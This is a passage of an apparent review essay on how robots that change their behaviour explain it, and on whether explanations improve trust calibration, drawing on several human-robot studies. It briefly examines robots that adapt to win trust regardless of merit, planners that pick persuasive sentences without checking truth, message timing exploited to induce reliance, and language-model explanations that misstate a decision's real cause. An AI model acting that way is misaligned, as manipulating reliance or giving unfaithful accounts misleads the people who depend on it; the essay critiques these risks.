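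| | Silent | Announced the change | Announced and gave a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 10 (7.08 before the first session) | 6.68 | 7.52 | 7.84 |
| Share of time spent watching the robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Zhu compared the conditions using Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if two conditions differ than if they do not. For trust, the factor was 7.8 for the announcement alone versus silence and 42 for the announcement with a reason versus silence, both good evidence of a difference. The factor for adding a reason to the announcement was only 1.3, which is too weak to show whether the reason affected trust.

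The trust questionnaire inflates the benefit. Three of its 14 questions were about how often the robot would provide feedback, give appropriate information and communicate with people, so a silent robot was bound to score poorly on them. An increase of about four points on those three questions would account for the whole difference between silence and the bare announcement.

Time spent watching the robot is a better sign of reliance. People watched it less when it gave a reason than when it was silent (Bayes factor 23), although the overall comparison of the three conditions was inconclusive. Some participants said they turned round more often when the robot was silent because they had no other way to find out what it was doing. The announcement gave them that information, while the reason mostly repeated what the screen already showed. Several people found the longer message wordy.

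Watching the robot less was sensible as long as it collected the colour it had announced. Zhu did not test a robot that announced one colour and collected another, or one that chose the wrong colour, so we cannot tell whether participants would have noticed. Zhu also did not test a robot that explained after switching. The experiment therefore supports explaining without being asked, but it does not show whether explaining before the change is better than explaining after it.

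### Waiting until the person has to decide

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found that a robot could repair trust by speaking when the person next had to decide whether to rely on it, but not by speaking immediately after its mistake. In an online simulation of an office, a robot guided 319 participants to a meeting room, taking a roundabout route in every group but one. After a fire alarm, they had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, follow a sign to another exit at about the same distance, or find their own way.

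When the robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71% of people followed it in the emergency. When it had taken a roundabout route and offered no message, only 24% did. Some participants saw an apology or the message "I promise to be a better guide next time" when they reached the meeting room. Others saw an almost identical apology or promise during the emergency, with "next time" in the promise changed to "this time". Both messages significantly increased the share who followed the robot when shown during the emergency (p < 0.001 for each), but neither did when shown at the meeting room.

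The researchers had predicted that timing would make no difference. In a direct comparison, the later promise worked significantly better than the earlier one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the two apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). The evidence that timing mattered is therefore good for the promise and weaker for the apology. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" carries little weight because there may never be a next time.

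In a follow-up, *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) reproduced the main effect and tried to explain it. In one version they shortened a survey between the early message and the emergency, and in another they removed the emergency and asked people to leave the building.

| Share who followed the robot | Message after the mistake | Message at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 23% | 70% |
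| Shorter survey | 33% | 58% |
| No emergency | 42% | 50% |

When less time passed between the mistake and the decision, the early message seemed to work slightly better and the late one slightly worse, but neither change was statistically significant. Both changes would make sense if people gradually forget the mistake and the apology. Without an emergency, the late message's advantage shrank to 8 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.444), so the effect may be much weaker in ordinary work than in an emergency.

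People also needed time to read the message. When it stayed on the screen for five seconds, 68% of participants followed the robot, compared with 53% when it disappeared after three. Nayyar and Wagner excluded the 234 of their 558 participants who could not correctly identify the message afterwards. The results therefore describe people who noticed and remembered it, and fewer people would probably follow a robot in a noisy workshop.

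The late messages did not improve calibration. The robot had made the same mistake in every group that saw a message, and an apology or promise gave people little new evidence of how well it could find an exit. Yet in the follow-up, about three times as many people followed the robot when the message came late. A designer who wanted people to rely on a robot regardless of its ability could do the same by delaying the message until they had little time to think.

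An explanation could be more useful at that moment if it included information relevant to the decision, such as why the robot had taken the long route and whether the same problem affected the way out. Robinette and colleagues tested one reason during the emergency, "This exit is closer", which also increased the share of participants who followed the robot. But the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants did not check.

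In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues gave people a further reason to doubt the robot. After it had led them in a figure of eight, a crowd of simulated people ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another. The robot always spoke when people had to choose an exit, and the researchers varied what it said.

| Message | Share who followed the robot |
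|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ... because I am a robot | 25% |
| ... because I am an emergency robot | 32% |
| ... because I know the closest exit | 44% |

The last message worked significantly better than silence or a simple request to follow. The reason "because I am a robot", which contains almost no information, did not work significantly better than the simple request. People therefore seem to have paid some attention to content, but they could not judge whether it was true. The two exits were in fact equally far away.

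A longer explanation slowed people down without making them more likely to follow the robot. In a second experiment, the robot either said briefly that it knew the closest exit or gave a much longer account of the emergency and its own abilities. About the same share of people followed it (42% and 39%), but they took 7.47 seconds longer to get out with the long message. Most groups in the first experiment had needed only 30 to 34 seconds. Nayyar and colleagues report p = 0.004 for the delay, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.05, so the evidence may be weaker than it appears.

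An explanation given straight after a trust violation may still help. In the firefighting game of Webb and colleagues, the benefit of an immediate explanation appeared after players had seen the robot cooperate again. The evacuees had to decide before they had seen their robot do anything else. A robot could also give its reason at once and repeat it briefly at the next decision, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

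### Whether earlier is better

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied when a robot gives a spoken explanation while keeping the wording fixed. The nearest recent equivalent, *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), varied when a robot turned a peg to show how a person should pick it up. When the robot turned the peg late, people took longer to pick it up and succeeded less often, partly because the robot held it in place for only 550 milliseconds, which left too little time to act on the information. The experiment measured performance, not trust, and used a movement rather than a spoken explanation, which takes time to listen to.

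Speech takes time, and *Timing the Message* (2025) describes the trade-off between a timely message and an informative one as underexplored. An early explanation can also interrupt the work. A worker aligning a hinge may miss the message or misalign the hinge, and may have forgotten the reason by the time the brackets arrive. The participants in the river mission counted barrels just as well when the robot spoke, but many assembly tasks are more demanding. Unless the change is urgent or could hurt someone, the robot should probably wait for a pause in the work to explain it, as long as the pause comes before the robot acts.

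Early warnings are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a pallet blocks the panels on 5 of 100 trips. From across the room, the robot detects 90% of the real blockages but reports a blockage on 5% of the clear trips. On average, it will give 4.5 correct warnings and 4.75 false ones, so more than half will be false. If moving closer reduces the false reports to 1% of clear trips, only about one warning in six will be false, but the worker will have less time to respond. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever blockages are rare.

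LeMasurier and colleagues did not test false alarms. A robot that announces every doubtful reading may lead its partner to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. Some viewers in the study recognised a related trade-off, and one said that a delay made sense if the robot used the time to look for a solution before reporting the problem.

This applies less to a decision the robot has already made. "I am bringing the brackets next" does not depend on a forecast about the pallet, and the robot can make it true by bringing them. But if somebody moves the pallet before then, the robot must either carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense or change its plan again and explain that too.

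Some changes leave no time for a warning. A robot that stops because a hand has entered its path should stop first and explain afterwards. It also can't warn of a slipping gripper if it detects the slip only when the panel moves. Tabatabaei and colleagues point out that a robot may detect a failure fully, partly or not at all, so sometimes it can't explain even afterwards. Its partner may notice the failure first, and the robot then needs to be able to say that it doesn't know why it happened.

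This also makes timing difficult to study outside the laboratory. Robots will tend to explain predictable changes early and sudden ones late, so people may trust early explanations more simply because the changes were less alarming. For example, a real car might not have predicted the simulated truck's abrupt stop seven seconds in advance. A fair test would use only changes the robot can foresee and randomize whether the robot explains each one before or after acting.

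## Robots that adapt by algorithm and report what changed

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided in advance how the robot's behaviour would change. Kox and colleagues, for example, planned the turn towards the riverbed and wrote the sentence that explained it. In a robot at work, software picks a new route or order of tasks from what the robot has sensed and stored, then produces an explanation. Nobody can check all of these explanations in advance. A project page from UNSW, an Australian university, points out that nobody can formally verify in advance how a robot will behave, either, if it learns on the job.

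Computed changes are especially useful for research on trust, though, because the robot's decision has an actual cause in the software, which researchers can compare with the reason the robot gives. When a script makes the robot turn, the stated reason is only part of the story the researchers wrote.

### A robot that adapts to win trust

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, describe a robot that changes its behaviour when its operator seems to have lost trust in it. One operator may want the robot to cross a town quickly, while another wants it to keep well clear of obstacles, and the robot does not know which of them it is working for. Asking may be impractical, for instance during a search and rescue mission that lasts several days. The robot therefore estimates the operator's trust from what happens to its commands. Each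 command it completes counts as +1. Each command it fails to complete, or that the operator interrupts, counts as −1. The robot adds these up:

**trust estimate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ**

Here c is +1 or −1 for each command since the robot last changed its behaviour, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights let an interruption count for more if the robot injured somebody than if it was slow. If the total reaches +5, the robot classifies its behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. If the total falls to −5, the robot changes its behaviour and starts counting again. In between, it continues with the same behaviour and collects more evidence.

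In the simulations, the robot could change its speed, from 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and its "padding", the distance it tries to keep from obstacles, from 0.1 to 2 metres. These settings allowed 400 combinations. Whenever a combination's score fell to −5, the robot recorded the combination and how long the fall took, on the assumption that the faster the operator rejected a behaviour, the more they disliked it. A robot with no experience then randomly chose a combination similar to the one that had lasted longest.

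Once the robot found a combination that reached +5, it stored a "case" listing the rejected combinations, their times and the combination that worked. With its next operator, it compared the new list of rejections with those in its stored cases and switched directly to the combination that had worked in the most similar case. For example, if an operator keeps interrupting the robot at 1 metre per second, it may find a case in which an earlier operator rejected that speed about as quickly and was later content with 4 metres per second, so it switches to 4. Computer scientists call this method case-based reasoning.

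Floyd and Aha (2017) added a layer that lets the robot explain why it adapted. The robot builds the explanation from its stored cases, so it does not have to collect or learn anything more. The explanations refer to the operator's explicit feedback. For instance, the robot could say that it is now driving faster because the operator complained that it was slow.

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha acknowledge in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation* that without explicit feedback, the robot does not know why the operator is dissatisfied or what it should change. A robot with only interruptions as evidence could truthfully say "You stopped me five times, so I am trying a higher speed", but it would be guessing if it said "You want me to go faster".

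A robot can report its decision correctly and still leave out the reason for it. In the simulations, an operator who cared about speed never accepted a padding of 0.9 metres, although 0.8 and 1.0 both worked. At 0.9 metres, the robot's route went through a narrow gap between two objects, where it had to slow down so much that it missed the time limit. At 1.0 metres, it could no longer use the gap and took a slightly longer but much easier route. If the robot then said that it was keeping further from obstacles because the operator had interrupted it, that would be true, but the operator would probably wonder when they had asked for more clearance. The gap would explain the change, but the stored case doesn't include it.

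### What a simulated operator can show

Floyd and colleagues tested the system with computer programs as operators. Each program sent the robot to a destination and used fixed rules to decide when to interrupt it. The speed-focused program had a 95% probability of interrupting the robot if it took longer than 15 seconds, but only 5% if it hit something. The safety-focused program reversed these probabilities, and the balanced program used 95% for both. All three interrupted a robot that got stuck.

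| Simulated operator | Behaviours tried, random search | Behaviours tried, with stored cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| A random one of the three | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The figures are averages over 500 trials for each row. Stored cases eliminated almost the whole search. No command can lower the total by more than 1, so it takes at least five failed or interrupted commands to reject each behaviour. A search through 20 behaviours takes nearly a hundred, and a human operator would have given up long before then. Stored cases help only once the robot has experience, because a robot without a suitable case still has to search at random.

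Floyd and Aha report that the robot's explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of its behaviour. This is a good result as a test of the software, since it shows that the robot can work out and report which of its faults the simulated operator was reacting to. But it provides almost no evidence about human trust, because a simulated operator doesn't process the explanations and so cannot doubt, misunderstand or feel reassured by them. Its trust consists only of the rules that determine when it interrupts, and the robot's explanations don't change those rules.

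Simulated operators are also unrealistically consistent. If every command has a weight of 1, a behaviour that a simulated operator interrupts 95% of the time has about one chance in 2.5 million of reaching +5 before −5. People interrupt robots for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as a ringing telephone or a changed order. Floyd and colleagues assume that such interruptions are rare. If a worker is happy with the robot but stops 40% of its jobs for such reasons, the total will reach −5 first about 12% of the time. The robot will then abandon the behaviour and wrongly explain that the worker was dissatisfied with it.

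Some evidence suggests that interruptions reflect trust in real people. Floyd and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaniarasu and colleagues that used a similar measure, based on how often operators warned the robot or took manual control. The measure agreed closely with the operators' answers to trust surveys. This supports the robot's method of estimating trust, but not the idea that explaining the resulting changes in behaviour makes trust more accurate.

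I would be more worried about the goal itself.

This robot adapts to win its operator's trust whether or not it deserves it, and a safety engineer might well object to that. The speed-focused program gave little weight to collisions, so the robot classed a padding of 0.1 metres as trustworthy. An honest explanation could help. An operator who heard "I am driving closer to obstacles because you rarely stop me when I hit one" would learn something about their own supervision and might start to interrupt more.

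### Telling a partner what to do

The table-carrying robot described at the start also adapts to its partner, but it has a preferred way to do the job. The pair can carry the table out of the room with the robot facing the door or facing away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor can then detect the exit, but a partner who does not know this may try to turn the table the other way. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave the robot the option of speaking when that happens.

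The robot's model of its partner has two parts. Adaptability is the probability that the partner switches to the robot's direction after the two have pulled in opposite directions. Compliance is the probability that the partner switches after a spoken command. The robot starts with estimates of both probabilities, based on earlier participants, and revises them after each response.

A simplified calculation shows how these estimates guide the robot. The better way of carrying the table is worth 20 points and the other way 15, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. If the robot gives way now, it gets 15. If it makes one more attempt to persuade its partner and then gives way, it can expect

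**0.9 × (20a + 15(1 − a))**

where a is the probability that the partner switches. The attempt is worthwhile if a is greater than one third. The model allows five levels of adaptability: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the robot considers them equally likely, the average is 0.5, so it should insist. If the partner then refuses once, the lower levels become more likely, the average drops to 0.25, and pulling again is no longer worthwhile. A command may still be, because compliance is a separate probability, and most people in the researchers' preliminary data obeyed a command at once. If the partner ignores the command as well, the robot turns the table their way in order to keep their trust. The full model plans further ahead, but it weighs the same considerations.

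Nikolaidis and colleagues compared two kinds of robot speech. In a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", the robot tells its partner what to do. In what they call a state-conveying action, it tells its partner something about itself, in this case "I think I know the best way of doing the task." They recruited 151 people online, who watched videos of the robot and clicked buttons to turn the table. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse way to turn it look quicker. Each person worked with one version of the robot and rated how much they agreed that it was trustworthy, from 1 to 5.

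| What the robot could do | Partners who adopted its direction | Trust compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Move the table | 60% | |
| Move the table and say it thinks it knows best | 79% | Equivalence not shown |
| Move the table and give commands | 100% | Equivalent |

Commands worked significantly better than silence (p < 0.001) and better than the robot's statement about itself (p = 0.003). The statement did not work significantly better than silence.

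The researchers tested whether average trust ratings were equivalent, meaning no more than half a point apart. The robot that gave commands was rated equivalent to the silent one, but the test did not establish equivalence for the robot that said it knew best. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that this robot's statement failed to retain people's trust. The test does not quite show that, because failing to prove that two averages are close does not prove that they differ. The participants' comments are more persuasive. One wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether it "was programmed to oppose me".

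The researchers suspected "I think" made the robot sound unsure, so they tested "I know the best way of doing the task" on another 52 people. This time 90% adopted the robot's direction, not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust ratings were about the same. Several people still believed the robot was wrong.

Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the statement as telling people why the robot behaves as it does, but it contains no reason. The actual reason, which the robot never gave, was that it needed to see the door. Some people who had heard only commands guessed this, and one wrote that "it wanted to see the doorway". The experiment is therefore good evidence that people resent a machine that asks for deference, but it did not test whether they would have accepted a proper explanation. The researchers contrast their result with a driving study in which people preferred messages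 such as "There is an obstacle ahead". A driver can check that message by looking at the road, whereas people cannot tell by looking at a robot whether it knows best.

The success of the commands also needs careful interpretation, because the robot was right every time, which made full obedience the best possible outcome. People would presumably have obeyed a mistaken command just as readily. Some of them also gave way after the first disagreement and never heard a command.

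Another risk is that the planner chooses what to say by predicting how it will affect the partner's behaviour, without checking whether it is true. That did no harm here, because the robot was right about the better way. With twenty sentences to choose from, such a planner would pick the most effective one, so designers would need to limit it to sentences that were true at the time.

### Explaining how far the robot trusts the person

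An adaptive robot may also change its behaviour because its trust in its partner has fallen. *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether people want to be told about it. Forty people each played a seven-minute search and rescue game with a software agent. The agent kept a score from 0 to 1 for its trust in the player, starting at 0.7. A prompt reply to a request for help added 0.05, and correct information about a victim or an obstacle added 0.1. A slow reply, an ignored request or wrong information subtracted 0.1. The score also drifted towards 0.5 over time.

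The score determined how much the agent involved the player. Above 0.7, it asked for help and expected to get it. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it offered the player a choice even for jobs it could do alone, and between 0.3 and 0.5 it asked only about jobs that needed both of them. At 0.3 or below, it worked alone and reported the jobs it couldn't do.

The agent sent both groups messages about the current situation. It also told one group how its trust had changed and how that affected its behaviour. For example, it said it would keep searching alone because its trust was low, and would ask for help when its trust improved.

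The explanations made no significant difference to players' trust in the agent, which averaged 5.63 out of 7 with them and 5.40 without (p = 0.429). Satisfaction with the messages was 4.14 out of 5 with explanations and 3.56 without, which was not a significant difference either (p = 0.192), and the teams scored about the same number of points. The experiment was only large enough to detect a big difference, of roughly one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The comparison was also less clean than intended, because some messages in the group without explanations still mentioned that prompt replies build trust, and one gave the current score.

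Players' comments were more revealing than the averages. Nine players who got explanations felt that the agent trusted them too little or not at all, compared with two in the other group. They may have been right, since the agent's average trust in the middle of the game was 0.50 for players who got explanations and 0.59 for the others (p = 0.011). The explanations could have caused this lower trust, because they made the messages longer while the limit for a prompt reply stayed at 15 seconds. Two players who got explanations complained that the agent did not wait long enough.

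Guan's pilot tests revealed another problem with this kind of adaptation. When the agent's trust started at 0.5, it usually fell while players were still learning the game. The agent then asked for less help, which gave players fewer chances to regain its trust. An explanation might help a player do so, but only if the player can still do something that raises the agent's trust. At the cabinet bench, a robot that has stopped asking its worker for help because of slow replies will get no new replies to show that the worker was slow only that morning.

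*Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams* (Loghin, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, reported a much more favourable result with a similar game. Half of the 56 players received three summaries during the game, which paused each time until they had read everything. The summaries showed how each of the player's actions had affected the agent's trust, why the agent had or had not relied on the player, and how much it now trusted them to search, remove obstacles and rescue victims. Players who received the summaries gave the agent 4.25 out of 5 for trust, compared with 3.56 for the others (p = 0.0012), and were also more satisfied.

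People may prefer a summary during a pause to a stream of remarks, but other differences between the groups could also explain the results. One player liked being able to see "exactly what I did wrong" and correct it. But the summaries also reported which rooms the team had searched and how much time was left, which would be useful even to players who didn't care about the agent's opinion of them. Of the players who got summaries, 82% were studying or had studied computer science, compared with half of the others. Ten players without summaries used Windows laptops, on which the game ran more slowly. In the group with summaries, answers to the trust questions were not consistent enough to form a reliable scale.

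Players followed the agent's recommendations 2.5 times per game on average with summaries and 3.0 times without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). So the players reported more trust but did not rely on the agent more. Neither thesis varied how good the agent's recommendations were, so we cannot tell from either whether the players' trust was appropriate.

### Showing what the robot has learned

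When a robot learns from demonstrations, people have a more practical reason to care about its explanations, because they are also its teachers. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) surveys ways for such robots to reveal what they have learned. Some do so through their behaviour. For example, a robot arm might show its teacher two ways of moving a chair leg that begin with the same grasp but end in different places. The teacher can infer that the robot has learned how to pick up the leg but not where to put it. Others use a separate signal, such as a highlighted area on a screen or a wristband that vibrates when the robot is unsure.

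Habibian and colleagues find three benefits across the studies: people teach better, they trust the robot more, and the two partners adapt to each other more easily. Better teaching is probably the most important for calibration. A teacher who knows that a self-driving car is uncertain about merging can demonstrate merging instead of driving at random, so the car learns from fewer examples. Most explanations can only bring a person's trust closer to the robot's ability, but this kind can also improve that ability, so that more of the trust is deserved.

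The finding on trust is less precise. The review says that revealing what the robot has learned aligns people's trust with its abilities, but many of the studies it draws on measured only whether trust went up, often with a questionnaire afterwards. The reviewers claim only that studies tend to find higher trust or something close to it, not that such communication always increases trust under any one definition. They also warn that learning robots can still confuse or mislead people even when they use the methods in the review.

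A detailed display gives a fuller picture of what the robot has learned but takes longer to understand. Habibian and colleagues cite a study in which richer feedback made people more aware of the situation but also increased their mental workload. They also point out that engineers try to make robots learn from as little human help as possible, but a teacher who takes less part sees less of what the robot has and has not learned.

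To try out the ideas in their review, Habibian and colleagues had 12 people teach a robot arm to fit legs to a small chair. The arm's software trained several neural networks on the same corrections, each from a different random starting point. It treated similar proposed movements as a sign of confidence, and the arm signalled that it was unsure when the proposals differed too much. People taught the arm with no extra signal, with a computer screen, and with an augmented-reality headset and a vibrating wristband. They report that communicating the robot's learning improved the interaction for both the person and the robot.

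The signal in this study comes directly from the networks that control the arm, so it is hard to fake. It can still mislead, because all the networks learn from the same teacher. If the teacher never showed the arm how to handle a cracked leg, the networks might all produce the same wrong movement, and the arm would give no warning when one was most needed.

### When the robot adapts but gives no account of it

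People may trust an adaptive robot partly because it adapts, even without any explanation. Heron and Lau (2026) tested this in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* with Misty-II, a small social robot that held conversations without a hidden human operator. Participants sat alone with it and tried to find out who had taken a missing robot. First they asked it yes-or-no questions to pick out a suspect from 24 candidates. Then they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location. Misty did not know the location either, but it could suggest ways to interpret the logs.

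One version of the robot only answered questions and checked in briefly when the participant fell silent. The other, which Heron and Lau call responsive, adapted its help to signs of hesitation, frustration or difficulty, and offered hints and encouragement before the participant asked.

| Average result, main analysis of 24 people | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, industrial collaboration scale (0 to 100) | 39 | 67 |
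| Trust, perceived performance scale (0 to 100) | 59 | 77 |
| Task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Turns with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Turns with encouragement | 0% | 36% |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.022), but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.47). Some of the extra trust may still have been deserved, since the responsive robot gave more useful guidance and 24 people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy. As Heron and Lau acknowledge, the experiment cannot show how much, because the responsive robot differed in many ways at once, including how much it reasoned aloud and how often it said "we".

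The result also depends on which participants are included. Heron and Lau excluded five of their 29 participants because the robot's speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of turns. With everyone included, the estimated benefit fell from 15.0 to 7.2 points on the first scale and from 12.8 to 7.0 on the second, and the plausible range for each then included zero. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how the robot works when it can recognise speech, but workshops are noisy, and a robot that adapts to what people say will sometimes adapt to words it has misheard. Missed appointments had also disrupted the random assignment to the two versions, although the groups were similar in age, gender and attitudes to robots.

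This is another reason to include a comparison robot that adapts in the same way but does not report the change. Without one, a study may attribute trust to the explanation when the adaptation caused it.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the robot's decision, even if the robot was wrong about the world, as with the robot that mistakes a shadow for a pallet. An explanation that cites a real pallet is unfaithful if the robot changed its plan for some other reason.

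Explanations drawn from a record of the decision have a good chance of being faithful. Floyd and Aha's robot reports events that its adaptation software used. LeMasurier's assumption checks report conditions that the software has tested, and robots that plan with probabilities can base explanations on their own calculations. Such explanations are incomplete, as the narrow gap showed, although the causes they state did play a part in the decision. Floyd's robot might also choose its new speed because an earlier operator had been happy with it, and a full account would have to mention that operator too.

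Robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, make this much harder. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, point out that such a model may both choose the robot's behaviour and explain it. They call explanations that a model produces afterwards "performative rationalisations", which give the appearance of accountability without providing it. If somebody asks the robot why it brought the brackets first, the model generates a likely answer. That answer may be right, but nothing guarantees that it matches what determined the choice. Mazzola and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2025. Both publications are position papers and don't measure how common the problem is.

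Doğan and colleagues give the example of a robot that says "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The robot might have misread the gaze or speech of a neurodivergent person who was at ease. The considerate wording makes the mistake harder to notice and object to. They want robots to adapt their explanations to the listener, for instance by using simpler words or pictures for a child, and they recommend designing these explanations with the people who will hear them. They also say that personalising an explanation while keeping it faithful is an open problem. Each rewording for a different listener could drop the real cause or add an invented one.

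The responsive Misty robot, which used a language model for its conversation, made remarks such as "I can tell you're frustrated". Its software detected about one frustrated response per session on average, but the robot expressed empathy or acknowledged the person's feelings about four times per session (13% of about 33 turns). Some of those remarks may have been reactions to other signs, such as enthusiasm or obvious difficulty. Researchers could begin to check how many had any basis by matching each remark to what the software had detected just before it.

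A sensible compromise is to let ordinary software make and record the decision, and to use the language model only to put the record into words. The record might include the blocked panels, the probable cause (a pallet) and the robot's confidence (80%). The model could then write a natural sentence, and a simple program could check that it contained all three facts and nothing else. Without this check, the model might add that the brackets would save the worker time, even though nobody had calculated whether they would.

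When no readable record exists, engineers can test a stated cause by removing it and running the decision again. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot chooses brackets in 19 out of 20 runs with the pallet in its map, and in 18 out of 20 with the pallet deleted. That would mean the pallet made hardly any difference, however convincing the explanation sounded. The test needs repeated runs because a language model may answer differently each time. It can also mislead when either of two causes, such as the pallet and a slipping gripper, would have been enough alone. Deleting only one then changes nothing, even though both were good reasons.

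Faithful explanations matter most to workers who check them. If a robot's gripper is slipping but the robot attributes its change of behaviour to a nearby pallet, a worker who checks will see the pallet and trust the robot more, just before the robot lifts a heavy panel.

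## Experiments in which the robot is sometimes wrong

Testing calibration requires a robot that is sometimes wrong, and a few research groups have given people such robots. Most of these robots do not adapt. When a camera misses something or a gripper fails, they carry on as before. The people working with them still face much the same choice as the worker at the cabinet bench, who has to decide whether to go along with the robot this time.

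### A scout with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) teamed 160 people online with a simulated scout robot and analysed the results of 140 of them. Each person went on three missions to search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building first and called it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died and had to search the whole town again. People found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they went in.

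One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong. This robot did not adapt, since it had the same faulty camera and the same way of deciding in all three missions.

The robot made its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method of planning when some facts are hidden. The model includes the possible states of the world, the robot's options and their likely effects, the readings its sensors might give, and how often those readings are wrong. It also includes a reward that weighs the teammate's health against lost time. After each scan, the robot updates its estimate of the danger, calculates the expected reward of saying "safe" and of saying "dangerous", and chooses the answer with the higher expected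 reward. Sentence templates can put any part of this model into words.

| Part of the model | What the robot can tell its teammate |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Belief | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Likely outcome | The chance of injury without protective gear is 33% |
| Sensor reading | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
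| Sensor accuracy | The camera software misses armed gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward | Going in without gear is dangerous, and the gear costs only a little time |

A robot that changed its route could use the same templates, and one that began to put speed before safety could report its new weights. Wang and colleagues tested two of the six. Some people heard the robot's verdict with a confidence figure, some with readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone, and the rest heard only the verdict.

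An explanation of this kind can expose a mistake that the robot has not noticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all buildings hold gunmen. The robot assumes that its camera is wrong 10% of the time and its microphone 30% of the time. If the camera shows nobody and the microphone picks up a friendly conversation, the robot calculates a 95% chance that the building is safe. If the camera shows nobody but the conversation sounds hostile, the chance is

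**(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%**

The robot might say "safe" both times, but the lower figure may mean that its sensors conflict, so a careful person might overrule the robot. With a one-in-five chance of dying, spending a minute on the gear is worthwhile if starting again would take more than about five minutes.

The robot's stated confidence of 79% is also far too high. If the camera is blind, only the microphone provides evidence, and the building is safe just 30% of the time. The stated confidence still helps, because it is lower when the robot is more likely to be wrong. In Lee and See's terms, it has poor calibration but useful resolution.

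| | Confidence figure | Sensor readings | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty camera:** trust in the robot's ability, out of 7 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Followed the recommendation | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Made the correct decision | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| **Always right:** trust in the robot's ability, out of 7 | 6.18 | 6.57 | 6.39 |
| Followed the recommendation | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
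| Made the correct decision | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.4% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust and correct decisions when the robot was faulty. Neither had a significant effect on any measure when the robot was faultless.

Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made the correct decision about 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that, while both groups who heard explanations did better. Persuading people to obey could not have raised their accuracy above 83%, so the explanations must have helped them recognise at least some of the robot's mistakes.

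The results also allow a rough estimate of the discrimination score defined earlier. If r is the share of right recommendations that people followed and w is the share of wrong ones, then with one recommendation in six wrong:

**followed = ⅚r + ⅙w**

**correct = ⅚r + ⅙(1 − w)**

| Faulty robot (estimates) | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
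| Confidence figure | 96% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 0.6 |
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% | 0.2 |

These estimates assume that every group met the same share of wrong recommendations, which is not quite true because people who died had to search some buildings again. But the groups rank in the same order for any plausible share. Explanations seem to have added 0.4 or 0.5 to discrimination, which is the best evidence so far that they can improve calibration.

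The average rate of compliance does not show this improvement. Across both robots, explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the recommendations (p = 0.466). With the faulty robot, people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often, and these changes partly cancelled out.

The trust ratings suggest the opposite. People who heard only verdicts rated the faultless robot about two points above the one with the broken camera. When people were also given confidence figures, the two robots scored almost the same, 6.18 and 6.15. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the explanations made people's trust much less calibrated to the robots' reliability.

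Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. This is a fair defence, because a scout that sometimes misses gunmen but shows when it is unsure is a better partner than one that misses just as many and doesn't. But that trust would become dangerous if the robot lost its microphone or somebody switched off the explanations to save time, because people would still trust the robot but could no longer spot its mistakes.

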